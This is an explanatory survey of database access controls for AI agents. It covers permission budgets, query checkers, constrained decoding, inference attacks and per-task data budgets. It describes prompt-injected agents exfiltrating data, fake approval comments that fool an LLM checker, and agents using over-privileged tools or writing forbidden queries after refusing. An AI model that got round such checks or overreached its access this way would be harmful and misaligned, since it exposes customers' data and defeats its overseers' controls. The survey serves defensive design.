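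The support task already involves untrusted tickets and sensitive customer data, so s is 3. Borrowing the right to read customer 5001's records for 10 minutes would use 30 units (3 × 1 × 1 × 10), a small part of the 600-unit budget in the paper's example. But if the agent then tried to email its reply to the customer, the system would block the email, because sending email is the third condition. A person would have to send the message or approve an exception. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the rule blocks some legitimate work.

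A simulated attack on a coding agent illustrates the system. A malicious message tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it, and the agent requests access to one more private repository every minute. The cost rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute, and the budget cannot support a ninth repository. The budget only limits how much private code the agent can hold. The ban on the forbidden combination stops the theft by blocking the attempt to publish. The numbers come from settings chosen to make the behaviour visible, and nobody has yet tested the system with a real agent.

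The budget is a weaker limit on database reads because it depends on how long access lasts, and a query may take less than a second. Suppose each customer counts as one resource and the budget is full. With the same settings, an agent that gave up access to each customer's records after one second could read about 70 customers' records in just over a minute before the rising value of h blocked the next request. Parkinson and colleagues recognise that disclosure can happen in seconds. Where the harm cannot be undone, they suggest banning such access or requiring approval for each use.

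The charge per cell also depends on how finely the company has divided its data. Permission to read the whole `tickets` table carries the same charge as permission to read customer 5001's records alone, because both have a w of 1. If the table-wide permission is the smallest the agent can borrow, the agent is charged 3 units per minute for access to 200,000 cells. Borrowing permissions for a limited time therefore doesn't replace narrow permissions, and it helps most when the company already has permissions for one customer or one case.

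### When a broad permission stays available

A narrow permission limits an agent only if the agent cannot get the same data with a broader one. A company might add a tool that reads one customer's tickets but leave the old database tool connected in case a task needs it, hoping the agent will choose the narrow tool when it is enough.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents make that choice. They wrote 544 scenarios in eight fields, including databases, business and healthcare. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task on its own, so the agent never needed a higher-privilege tool.

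The agent had up to five turns. The simulation imitated everyday faults by making calls to the narrow tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to privileges, such as a lost connection. The agent could retry the same tool, try another narrow one or switch to a broad one. Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool while a suitable narrow one remained available.

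Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The table shows results for six models in the database scenarios and in scenarios from all fields where the broad tool exposed more data than the task needed.

| Model | Database scenarios | Scenarios with excess data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.9% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 26.5% | 38.4% |
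| Qwen3.5-397B | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 49.5% |

Lapse rates differ widely between models, and newer models may do better. But even a low rate matters to a company that runs thousands of tasks, since each lapse can expose the whole database.

GPT-5.2 chose broad tools more often after narrow ones failed. It chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 of the 544 scenarios, but switched to a broad tool in 13 more scenarios after one narrow tool failed and in another 35 after two failed. A person might do the same after two connection errors, and in real work the broad tool is sometimes the only one that works. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how readily agents switch to broad tools when narrow ones fail than of how often they would do so in a particular company.

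Row and column rules regularly produce errors and empty results even when they work properly. An agent that gets "permission denied" has a more obvious reason to try a broader tool than one that loses its connection. Yang and colleagues did not test such refusals, so the effect of refusals could be larger or smaller than the one they measured.

Telling the agent to prefer narrow tools helped, but the benefit weakened once those tools had failed. Training it to do so worked better. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on examples of good choices and then rewarded it for staying with narrow tools. Its rate of over-privileged choices fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little effect on its general abilities. General safety training did not reliably help. It made another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, far more likely to refuse harmful requests, but over-privileged choices rose from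 50.4% to 60.7%.

Even the trained model chose a broad tool in more than a quarter of scenarios, and none of these tests included an attacker. An attacker can write a ticket that instructs the agent to use the broad tool. If the company gives the agent a session for customer 4812 that can read only 63 cells, but leaves the application's old login where the agent can use it, a hijacked agent can still read all 282,000 cells.

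## Checking each query the agent writes

Software between an agent and a database can check each query before the database runs it. A company can then grant a query-level permission, which allows only certain queries or kinds of query. *SoK* (2017), a survey of protected database search, calls this query control because it limits which queries are acceptable, not which tables or records a user can see. One such rule requires every query to specify at least five columns, which prevents very broad searches.

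### A fixed list of approved queries

The narrowest version is a list of queries that an administrator has written in advance, with blanks for values. For the summary of customer 4812's tickets, one entry could be:

```
SELECT ticket_id, customer_id, status, subject, message
FROM tickets
WHERE customer_id = :customer AND status = 'open';
```

Another entry would fetch the customer's number, name and plan. The agent picks an entry, and the database receives the value for `:customer` separately from the SQL and treats it only as data. An agent that supplies `4812 OR true` therefore gets an error instead of the whole table.

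The administrator can read every query the agent can run and see which columns each one returns. None of these queries references `api_tokens`, so a hidden instruction in a ticket cannot make the agent read the tokens.

As with parameterised views, the agent must not be able to choose the customer number. *Extracting Database Access-Control Policies From Web Applications* (2024) separates session parameters, such as the number of the logged-in user, from request parameters, which come from outside and may be false. Only session parameters may determine how much data a user can reach. If the ticketing software supplies customer number 4812, the two queries return only the 28 cells the task needs.

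Like a set of views, the list fails when someone asks an unforeseen question. It therefore suits jobs that a company repeats many times a day in the same form, but it gives up most of the flexibility of an agent that writes its own SQL.

A company doesn't have to write the list from scratch. The same 2024 paper describes Ote, a program that derives a web application's access policy from its code and expresses it as SELECT queries with blanks for session parameters. If support staff already view tickets on a web page, the queries behind that page would be a sensible start.

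*Blockaid* (2022) describes a more flexible checker for web applications, which can derive its own templates. In one example, calendar users may view an event only if they attend it. When a user requests event 42, Blockaid uses the result of an earlier query to confirm that the user attends it. It then generalises the decision into a template that lets any user view any event they attend. In the support database, a similar template could let the agent fetch a message once an earlier query has shown that its ticket belongs to customer 4812.

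### Comparing a query with the permitted set

A company that wants its agent to answer unforeseen questions can let it write any query and have a program check each one. The program parses the SQL and lists every table, column and operation the query uses. The query reaches the database only if all of them are permitted.

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, state the condition as

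Perm(Y) ⊆ Π_r

Here Y is the query, and Perm(Y) is the set of everything it uses, with each item written as a table, a column and an operation. Π_r is the set of items that role r may use. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand set.

Suppose the agent may run SELECT on the number, name and plan columns of `customers` and on all five columns of `tickets`. Its permitted set then has eight items. It sends this query:

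```
SELECT c.plan, t.subject
FROM customers c
JOIN tickets t ON t.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.customer_id = 4812 AND t.status = 'open';
```

The query uses five columns, and the agent may read all of them, so the checker allows it. The agent then tries another:

```
SELECT customer_id, name
FROM customers
WHERE date_of_birth < '1950-01-01';
```

| Query | Column | Use | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
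| Open tickets and plan | `customers.plan` | Output | Yes |
| | `customers.customer_id` | Join and filter | Yes |
| | `tickets.subject` | Output | Yes |
| | `tickets.customer_id` | Join | Yes |
| | `tickets.status` | Filter | Yes |
| Customers born before 1950 | `customers.customer_id` | Output | Yes |
| | `customers.name` | Output | Yes |
| | `customers.date_of_birth` | Filter | No |

The checker refuses the query about birth dates, even though it would return only permitted columns, because the filter reveals that every customer in the result was born before 1950. An agent that repeated the query for one customer, halving the range of dates each time, would need at most 16 queries to find an exact birth date within a century. Fei and colleagues therefore count columns used in joins, filters, grouping and sorting as well as those in the output.

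This check restricts columns but not rows. `SELECT message FROM tickets;` passes and returns all 40,000 messages, so the agent can still read 230,000 cells, as many as with column grants. The system in *Schema-First Retrieval* (2026) parses each query a language model writes. It refuses the query if it refers to a table outside the user's rights, and otherwise adds the row conditions those rights require. The added conditions have the same effect as row-level security inside the database.

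A checker can also misread a query. `SELECT *` names no columns, so the checker has to look up which ones the asterisk covers. A stored function may read a table that the query never mentions, so the company also has to decide which functions the agent may call. Some valid SQL can't be parsed at all. In *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026) report that SQLGlot, a widely used open-source parser, failed on 1,088 of 19,624 reference queries in one dataset, or 5.5%. A safe checker has to refuse any query it cannot parse, which blocks some legitimate work.

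Parsing a query identifies the columns it uses without relying on the agent to report them honestly. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) describes an experiment that put a parser, SQLGlot, between an agent and a database shared by four departments. SQLGlot extracted the columns from each query, so the agent could not conceal any. No sensitive column leaked in nine exchanges between departments, but nine is far too few to show how often such a check fails.

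### Asking a language model to apply the rules

A language model can apply the rules instead, either while it writes the query or as a separate checker. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) compared these arrangements on two text-to-SQL collections, in which a model must turn questions in ordinary language into SQL. One collection, Spider, covers many fairly simple databases, and the other, BIRD, has larger ones that resemble those of real companies. The study gave each database four roles, ranging from one with full access to one limited to a few harmless tables, and used a program to work out which questions could be answered with each role's access.

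In one arrangement, a model received the rules in its prompt and either wrote the query or refused. In another, it wrote the query without seeing the rules, and GPT-4o-mini then checked the query against them. Klisura and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) two small models on Spider questions paired with the correct query or refusal. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of required refusals that the system made.

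| Model writing the query | Spider, rules in prompt | Spider, second model checks | Spider, fine-tuned | BIRD, rules in prompt | BIRD, second model checks | BIRD, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | | 0.701 | 0.852 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 0.832 | 0.883 | | 0.757 | 0.851 | |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.878 | 0.633 | 0.839 | 0.646 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.552 | 0.816 | 0.663 |

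The separate checker improved every score. It brought the weakest model almost level with the strongest, which suggests that the result depends mainly on the checking model. When Llama or Mistral checked GPT-4o-mini's queries on Spider, the score fell from 0.877 to about 0.67.

Fine-tuning produced the best score on Spider, but the benefit mostly disappeared on BIRD, whose databases the models had not seen in training. A company might therefore have to retrain a model for each database.

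Every arrangement performed worse with long sets of rules. When GPT-4o-mini checked its own queries on BIRD, it scored 0.904 with rule sets averaging about 2,700 characters and 0.690 with sets averaging 22,700. Klisura and colleagues report that leakage, the share of queries the system wrongly permitted, rose from 5.5% to 33%.

That leakage figure is hard to reconcile with the other results, which give the checker a recall of 0.974 under long rules. If this is recall for refusals, only 2.6% of forbidden queries got through. The GPT-4o-mini figures are consistent if they instead measure correct permits and leakage is a share of all queries. Then the checker let through over half of the forbidden queries under long rules and about 9% under short ones. The F1 scores are therefore better for comparing arrangements than for estimating how much data would leak.

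Small models sometimes began with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway. If the surrounding software runs any SQL it finds in the output, the refusal has no effect.

### Stronger models and harder databases

Fei and colleagues tested more capable models, partly on harder databases. They used a language model to write most of the roles for 53 databases from Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, which has long, complicated schemas and some tasks that change data. Four people with database expertise reviewed the roles, and a parser then labelled 21,502 question-role pairs as allowed or forbidden.

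Fei and colleagues gave each of 13 models the database's structure, the role's rules and a question. They counted a violation if the model wrote SQL for a forbidden question or used something off limits to answer an allowed one. The table shows violations as a share of all questions for five of the models.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
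| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoning | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

Roles forbade 47% of the questions in the Spider set, 65% in BIRD and 76% in LiveSQLBench. Snowflake-R1-7B, a model trained to write SQL, hardly ever refused, so its violation rates were close to or above those shares. GPT-5 did much better, and it wrongly refused only 0.7% to 4.5% of questions. Violations became more common as queries joined more tables. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

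Many violations would not disclose forbidden data. In an average run of 1,534 BIRD questions, GPT-5-mini committed about 194 violations. It tried to use a real column that the role could not read in only 69 of them. In almost all the others, it used permitted columns to answer a question it should have refused. For example, an agent that may not read postal addresses might answer a question about customers in Leeds by searching ticket messages for "Leeds". A subset check would allow that query, and the answer would probably be wrong.

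Fine-tuning again made models refuse more without making them much better at telling which questions to refuse. Fine-tuning Llama3-SQLCoder-8B cut violations on Spider from 50.4% to 5.6% but raised wrongful refusals from zero to 20.4%. On BIRD, the share of allowed questions that the model answered correctly and within the rules fell from 38.2% to 17.0%.

Worked examples in the prompt did not reliably help either. On LiveSQLBench, they raised Gemma 3 27B's score from 32% to 36% but lowered a DeepSeek model's score by nearly six points. The score combines violations and wrongful refusals, and higher is better.

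### Hiding the forbidden columns

A company might try leaving forbidden tables and columns out of the description it gives the model. A model that isn't given the name `date_of_birth` should be less likely to write it. Fei and colleagues tested this on BIRD with five models and got mixed results.

| Model | Violations with everything visible | Violations with forbidden parts hidden |
|---|---|---|
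| Snowflake-R1-7B | 65.1% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.2% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Coder | 49.9% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.7% | 26.8% |

The four weaker models improved, while GPT-5-mini's violations more than doubled. It wrote more queries using permitted columns for questions it should have refused. It also tried to query real forbidden columns 144 times per run, up from 69, even though it was no longer shown their names. Column names are often easy to guess, and a model that isn't told a column is off limits has less basis for avoiding it.

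Hiding the forbidden columns from the model did reduce the most damaging violations, those in which the forbidden query would have returned the right answer. They fell from 329 to 54 per run for DeepSeek V3.2 Coder and from 43 to 30 for GPT-5-mini. But proper column grants in the database would have blocked access to those columns anyway. With such grants in place, it seems better to tell a capable model which columns exist and which it may not use, unless the column names are confidential. GPT-5-mini is the only strong model in this comparison, so other strong models may behave differently.

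### Blocking forbidden names as the model writes

Constrained decoding prevents a forbidden name from appearing in the query. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and software called a decoder uses the scores to pick one. If the decoder sets a token's score to minus infinity, the model cannot produce that token.

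PCC-SQL, the decoder that Miyamoto and colleagues built, also takes account of how a query uses each column. An administrator gives every column one of four labels:

| Label | Output | Join or filter | Inside COUNT, SUM or AVG | Possible use in the support database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Plan |
| ConditionOnly | No | Yes | No | Email address |
| AggregateOnly | No | No | Yes | Date of birth |
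| Hidden | No | No | No | Card digits |

PCC-SQL tracks which part of the query the model is writing. The decoder blocks `email` after `SELECT name,` but allows it after `WHERE`, so the agent can find the customer with a known email address but cannot list everyone's addresses. If no permitted column is available at some point, the decoder discards the query and refuses.

These labels allow useful queries that a plain subset check would reject, but they provide less protection. An agent can test guesses about a ConditionOnly column, just as it could search for a birthday. An average over a single customer's row is that customer's value.

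Miyamoto and colleagues tested three open models on 1,034 Spider questions and 1,534 BIRD questions. The models broke the rules on 4.8% to 42.4% of Spider questions when the rules were only in the prompt. With PCC-SQL, no model broke them on either set. The table shows the tradeoff in accuracy, measured as the share of allowed questions for which the query returned the right result.

| Model | Spider, prompt only | Spider, PCC-SQL | BIRD, prompt only | BIRD, PCC-SQL |
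|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 58.8% | 47.2% | 17.7% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 51.2% | 35.5% | 16.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 33.8% | 48.2% | 4.9% | 18.2% |

The two smaller models lost between 5 and 16 percentage points. The 32B model gained because putting the rules in its prompt had made it refuse far too often. It refused about 69% of all Spider questions that way, although the rules allowed about two-thirds of them. Under PCC-SQL, it refused about 17%.

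Blocking a name can also lead a model to write a query that runs but answers a different question. For Spider questions whose normal answer would break the rules, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B wrote a permitted, working query 88% of the time under PCC-SQL. Miyamoto and colleagues count these queries as successes but did not check whether they answered the questions. Some are successes, such as those that give an average salary instead of individual salaries.

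The finding of no violations also applies only to the SQL that PCC-SQL supports. PCC-SQL excludes several common constructions, including CASE expressions and window functions, but covers about 92% of the reference queries in both sets.

Arjmandi (2026) argues in *GRID* that no decoder of this kind, working from left to right, can fully enforce column rules. A SQL query lists its columns before its tables, so when a model writes `SELECT customer_id`, the decoder cannot yet tell whether the column will come from `customers` or `api_tokens`. PCC-SQL does not really contradict this, because it also validates the whole query and rejects it if that check fails.

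Arjmandi's system blocks forbidden commands and unknown names while the model writes a query, then checks the columns after parsing. If it finds a violation, it returns a description of the error to the model and allows one retry. On Spider, a model with 7 billion parameters had an accuracy 2.3 percentage points higher with this system than with no constraints. Arjmandi developed the system at a company that has applied for a patent on it, so an independent test would be useful.

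Telling the model about its mistake also works when a company cannot control the decoder, as is usual with commercial models. Miyamoto and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite a forbidden query up to three times. On Spider, violations fell from 20.4% to 0.5%, and correct answers to allowed questions rose from 69.4% to 76.9%, using about a third more tokens. On BIRD, violations fell from 17.8% to 5.0%, and correct answers were almost unchanged. A checker that refused any query still in violation after the last attempt should have stopped the remaining violations.

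### Saving queries and stopping attacks

Giving a model the access rules is useful even when the database enforces them. Fei and colleagues describe a sales analyst who may read sales but not employee records. The analyst asks which departments earn the most per employee, the model joins the two tables, and the database rejects the query. This prevents a leak but leaves the analyst without an answer. A model with the rules in its prompt could explain the problem at once or suggest a question that the sales table can answer.

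The evidence supports this use fairly well. Strong models followed the rules for most questions and rarely refused legitimate ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 often corrected its queries when it learned what was wrong. Even a model that breaks the rules one time in ten avoids many failed queries, provided that something else blocks the queries that break the rules.

A prompt injection can make a model ignore the rules in its prompt, so stopping such an attack requires a check that the model cannot override. The experiments by Klisura, Fei and Miyamoto and their colleagues included no injections and therefore do not measure how often injections would succeed. But they show that models break access rules even when nobody is trying to make them, which is reason enough not to rely on a model alone. Fei and colleagues recommend keeping enforcement in the database.

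A second model's scores overstate how well it protects against an attack. A hijacked agent could add a comment to its query falsely stating that an administrator has approved it, and the checking model would read the comment along with the SQL. Software can strip out comments, but an attacker can put similar text inside a filter value. Such text doesn't affect a parser, which extracts the same columns whatever the comment or value contains.

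Constrained decoding also works when the model has been manipulated, because the model cannot output a token that the decoder has removed. But it covers only the SQL that passes through that decoder. If the agent can also run a script with a database login, the script can send queries that the decoder would miss, as would a parser that checks only the ordinary query tool.

Column grants inside the database cover every query sent under the login, whichever tool sends it, and they don't depend on a separate parser reading the SQL correctly. A company should use them for any rule they can express. A checker in front of the database is worth adding for rules that grants handle badly, such as allowing email addresses in a filter but not in the output, or changing the permitted columns between tasks without creating a new login. It can also return an error message that names the column that caused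 a refusal and lists what the agent may use instead.

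## What permitted queries reveal together

A checker that judges one query at a time keeps no record of earlier results. An agent can therefore send a series of permitted queries and collect far more data than anyone meant to give it. The better measure is cumulative exposure, meaning all the distinct data released to one task across its queries.

### Paging and subtraction

Suppose the support company lets its agent read `tickets` but refuses any query that returns more than 100 rows. A hijacked agent can fetch the table one page at a time:

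```
SELECT ticket_id, message
FROM tickets
ORDER BY ticket_id
LIMIT 100 OFFSET 0;
```

LIMIT sets how many rows to return, and OFFSET sets how many to skip first. If the agent raises the offset by 100 each time, it can read all 40,000 messages in 400 queries without any single query breaking the rule. At one query per second, this takes less than seven minutes.

Totals can also reveal one person's data, even if the agent never sees that person's row. Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), give the example of a fictional college with 12 people on its payroll. The database reports totals only for groups of 2 to 10 people. Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so it refuses a direct request for her salary. But it answers two other requests:

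| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 5 | $90,000 |
| All women except computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |
| Difference | 1 | $15,000 |

The difference is Dodd's salary. The upper limit of 10 people is there to stop a similar trick, in which someone subtracts the total for the other 11 people from the total for everyone.

A larger minimum group would block this subtraction, but Denning and colleagues show that a questioner can usually find another. The questioner picks a group, called a tracker, such as the men. The total for the men plus Dodd is $119,000, and the total for the women, who include her, is $90,000. Together these totals count Dodd twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the full payroll of $194,000 from their sum of $209,000 leaves Dodd's salary, $15,000.

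A single tracker can reveal the statistics for any small group in the database in at most six queries. Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases have a tracker and that it is usually easy to find. They concluded that severe limits on group size would make the statistics useless and still not protect the records.

An agent that writes its own query conditions can easily build two groups that differ by only one customer. A fixed view such as `tickets_by_region` makes this harder because the company has chosen the groups. But suppose the company adds a second view that leaves out customers on a free trial. If a region has only one trial customer, subtracting the region's count in the second view from its count in the first gives that customer's number of tickets.

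### Restricting answers or adding noise

Access controls were not designed to limit what permitted queries reveal together. *Secure Databases* (1979) observes that they have "no notion of a history of information already given out". In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning distinguish access controls, which decide who may read which data, from inference controls, which aim to stop people deducing confidential facts by combining statistical answers.

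Inference controls either withhold some answers or make them less exact. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) describes several ways to withhold answers. One rule releases a table of counts only if its cells average at least 10 people. In the paper's example, a database describes 165 people by four attributes, such as sex or department, and the rule allows eight of the 16 possible tables. Even an allowed table may have a cell with one person in it, because the rule limits only the average.

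That rule works without a record of earlier queries. Other systems keep a record and refuse any answer that would reveal protected information when combined with previous answers. This can be more precise, but checking all the combinations takes a lot of computation. A refusal can also leak information, because the questioner can infer that the answer would have been revealing.

Denning and Schlorer reported that until the late 1970s, most studies found every conceivable control easy to get around, too restrictive or too costly to run. They were more hopeful about newer methods, many of which combined mild restrictions with random noise.

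Differential privacy is the modern, mathematical form of the second approach. It limits how much any one person's data can affect the answers. In its standard form, a program M that answers queries must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here D and D′ are any two databases that differ only in one person's data, and S is any set of possible answers. The chance of an answer in S may differ between the two by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more protection.

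Suppose nobody at the college earns more than $25,000, so adding or removing one person changes a total by at most that amount. With ε set to 1, the usual method adds random noise with an average size of $25,000 to each total. The difference between the two noisy totals reveals very little about Dodd's $15,000, but the women's total of $90,000 is typically wrong by $25,000 too. The same noise would hardly matter in totals for a company with 10,000 employees.

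The protection also weakens with each answer, because the values of ε add up. After two such totals, ε is 2 and the factor rises from about 2.7 to 7.4. A system with a fixed limit on total ε must eventually stop answering. Some limit is unavoidable, because an attacker who gets enough fairly accurate totals can reconstruct most of a table.

Differential privacy suits statistics about many people, but it can't help with the summary for customer 4812, because the agent needs that customer's actual plan and messages.

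### Policies on how records may be combined

Companies often restrict what people may do with data they are allowed to read. A hospital might let a doctor see customer profiles and health records but forbid joining the two without the patient's consent. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) proposes enforcing such restrictions on every query inside the database.

A policy names the tables it covers, a condition that each row of the result must meet, and what to do if a row fails. The condition can refer to the input rows that produced the result row. Summers's main privacy example allows a query to release information from receipts only if each result row combines receipts from more than one user. For the support database, the equivalent policy would be:

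```
SOURCE tickets
CONSTRAINT COUNT(DISTINCT tickets.customer_id) > 1
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

Suppose an agent counts the tickets on each plan:

```
SELECT c.plan, count(*) AS tickets
FROM tickets t
JOIN customers c ON c.customer_id = t.customer_id
GROUP BY c.plan;
```

A program called Passant rewrites this query before the database runs it. The new version also counts the customers behind each result row, removes the rows that fail and leaves the extra count out of the answer. It has the same effect as adding one line before the final semicolon:

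```
HAVING count(DISTINCT t.customer_id) > 1
```

If customer 4812 is the only one on the Enterprise plan, the database might produce these results:

| Plan | Tickets | Customers behind the row | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 21,000 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Professional | 18,988 | 3,999 | Yes |
| Enterprise | 12 | 1 | No |

The same policy would return nothing to an agent requesting individual messages, because each message comes from one customer. That suits an agent that only writes reports, but the support agent couldn't do its job. A policy can therefore look up who is asking and make exceptions. It can also restrict how a query changes data. In another of Summers's examples, a policy blocks an accounting agent from recording more than 50% of a meal receipt as a business expense, the limit in US tax law.

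Earlier systems could have checked such conditions by recording which input rows produced each result row, but this is slow. On the database system DuckDB, one recording method made some queries hundreds of times slower. Passant avoids keeping this record. As the query runs, it calculates only the figure that the policy requires.

Summers measured the overhead on DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server, using queries from TPC-H, a standard benchmark for business reporting. Average overhead was close to zero on all five. On DuckDB, only one query slowed by 10% or more. However, the test used a single policy, which checked the largest quantity behind each row. Counting distinct customers takes more work than finding a maximum, so the privacy policy above might slow queries more.

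Summers also compared Passant with language models that received a query, the first 100 rows of its result and up to 32 simple policies. Passant was correct and orders of magnitude faster, while the models became less reliable as the policies and data grew. The test was hard for the models because a typical policy limited the average quantity in the underlying data, which a model often cannot work out from 100 result rows.

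In a fairer test, GPT-5.2 judged 1,000 database updates, 30% of which broke a rule about the order in which an item could change state. Neither GPT-5.2 nor Passant made any mistakes, but Passant was about 100 times faster. A capable model can therefore apply a clear rule correctly, but Passant is fast enough to check every query and has no prompt for an attacker to manipulate.

Data Flow Control checks each query separately, so it does not stop an agent from working out a removed figure by subtraction. After receiving the two permitted rows in the table above, the agent can ask for the total number of tickets. The answer, 40,000, covers all 10,000 customers and passes the policy. Subtracting 21,000 and 18,988 from it leaves 12, the figure that Passant had removed.

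The method also doesn't cover queries with negation or recursion. Listing customers without open tickets requires negation, so the company would have to refuse an agent's query for that list or run it without the policy's protection.

In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, an earlier paper on the same project, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) acknowledge that a series of queries can violate a policy even when no single query does. They leave the problem open but suggest starting with conditions that, once violated, stay violated whatever the agent queries next. An older system, DataLawyer, can take previous queries into account, but according to Summers it more than doubles the running time of every query.

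### One account for the whole task

Counting the queries or rows that each task uses is a poor way for a company to measure exposure. One query can return a single cell or a whole table. A row count rises when an agent rereads data it already has, but a total computed from millions of records adds only one row.

Wu (2026), in *FactGate*, proposes counting distinct pieces of data instead. Minmin Wu, who works at China Telecom Global, is the sole author of this preprint and built the system it describes. FactGate is a gateway between agents and a company's reporting data, and it gives each task three budgets:

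| Budget | What it counts | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Values released | Distinct cells in the results | Paging through a table |
| Base facts used | Distinct rows and cells that the results depend on | Totals drawn from large amounts of data |
| Query outcomes | Distinct conditions tested and distinct successful queries | Guessing a value through repeated questions |

The gateway handles a task in five steps:

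1. A person approves the task, including the data it may use and the size of each budget. The approval applies to one frozen copy of the data.
2. The agent sends a query. FactGate checks that the approval covers it and looks for an identical query that it has already charged to the task.
3. If there is none, the database runs the query together with a second one that identifies the base facts behind the result. FactGate holds the result back.
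4. FactGate compares the result with a ledger of everything already charged to the task. If the new items would exceed any budget, it refuses the whole query.
5. Otherwise it records the charge, and only then makes the result available to the agent.

If FactGate released results before recording the charges, two agents working at the same time could each spend the last of the same budget.

Wu illustrates the accounting with a table of five rows and three columns, `id`, `dept` and `amt`. Three of the rows have the department S. If the table is called `payments`, the first query is:

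```
SELECT id, amt
FROM payments
WHERE dept = 'S';
```

The query returns two cells from each of three rows, so it counts as 6 values. It uses 12 base facts, four per row: the row's existence, the `dept` cell that the condition reads, and the two cells in the result. The 2 outcomes are the condition `dept = 'S'` and the query with its result.

The task has budgets of 6 values, 12 base facts and 7 outcomes. The agent then sends more queries:

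| Query | Values | Base facts | Outcomes | Total charged so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first query | 6 | 12 | 2 | 6 / 12 / 2 |
| `id` alone, then `amt` alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 / 12 / 4 |
| A page with two of the three rows | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 / 12 / 5 |
| The first query with `amt > 5` added | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 / 12 / 7 |
| An exact repeat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 / 12 / 7 |
| The rows for department T | Refused | Refused | Refused | 6 / 12 / 7 |

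Splitting or repeating a query doesn't get the agent any extra data, because it only returns values the agent already has. The query for department T would release new values, so FactGate refuses it. The refusal adds nothing to the three totals but uses up one of a limited number of attempts.

FactGate records budget use by an agent and its sub-agents in the same ledger, so the agent can't get around its budgets by delegating the work. A sub-agent that repeats the query for `id` alone uses no more of the budget, and one that requests department T gets the same refusal. A person must also approve each sub-agent.

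With a budget of 250 values, the agent that pages through `tickets` would get the first 100 ticket numbers and messages, which use 200 values. FactGate would block the second page. The attacker would have 100 messages instead of 40,000, although they could be the 100 most sensitive ones. FactGate counts every value equally, so a token uses no more of the budget than a ticket's status, and the company would still need to keep `api_tokens` out of the agent's reach.

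A session limited to customer 4812 doesn't need such a budget, because the agent can never read more than 63 cells, however many queries it sends. A budget is more useful when nobody can say in advance which records the task needs, as when one ticket refers to another. The company could let the agent search every ticket but release only 50 to it.

### What the budgets fail to stop

FactGate limits how much data the agent receives, but not what the agent can deduce from it. Dodd's employer could use the gateway and still answer both questions about the women's salaries, as long as the questions fit within the budgets.

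An agent can also find a hidden value, such as a date of birth, by halving the range of possible values with each question. Each question normally uses two outcomes, one for the new condition and one for the query. FactGate's default budget of 128 outcomes therefore allows 64 questions, far more than the 16 needed to find a date of birth. A smaller budget would stop the search early, but it would also limit how many different questions an agent could ask for a legitimate task.

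If FactGate refuses a query, the agent still learns that the result would have contained more new data than the remaining budgets allowed. After a successful query, it learns how many new items the result used. The cap on attempts limits how much the agent can learn this way, but each sub-agent has its own cap, so a task with more sub-agents can collect more refusals.

Each approved task has its own ledger, and a task that starts on the next frozen copy also begins at zero. An attacker who got ten tasks approved would have ten times the budget. Wu leaves it to the people who approve tasks to notice this.

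Choosing the budgets is also difficult. Wu replayed a sequence of 100 queries that used 10 distinct values, 18 base facts and 27 outcomes in total. Row-level security allowed all 100 because it sets no cumulative limit. FactGate, with each budget set at about 70% of the total, answered 36 queries, refused the next and released nothing after that. Those answers drew on at most 12 base facts. Limits on the number of rows and queries, also set at 70%, let through data based on all 18, probably because most of the 100 queries returned data the agent already had.

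The result shows that FactGate enforces its limits, but the sequence was tiny, and a company would not normally know a task's total in advance. If the budget is too small, the task fails partway through. In a simulation of eight budget sizes, the smallest that allowed all 23 legitimate queries also let an attacker recover the secret, while smaller budgets stopped the attack but blocked some of those queries.

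### What the accounting costs

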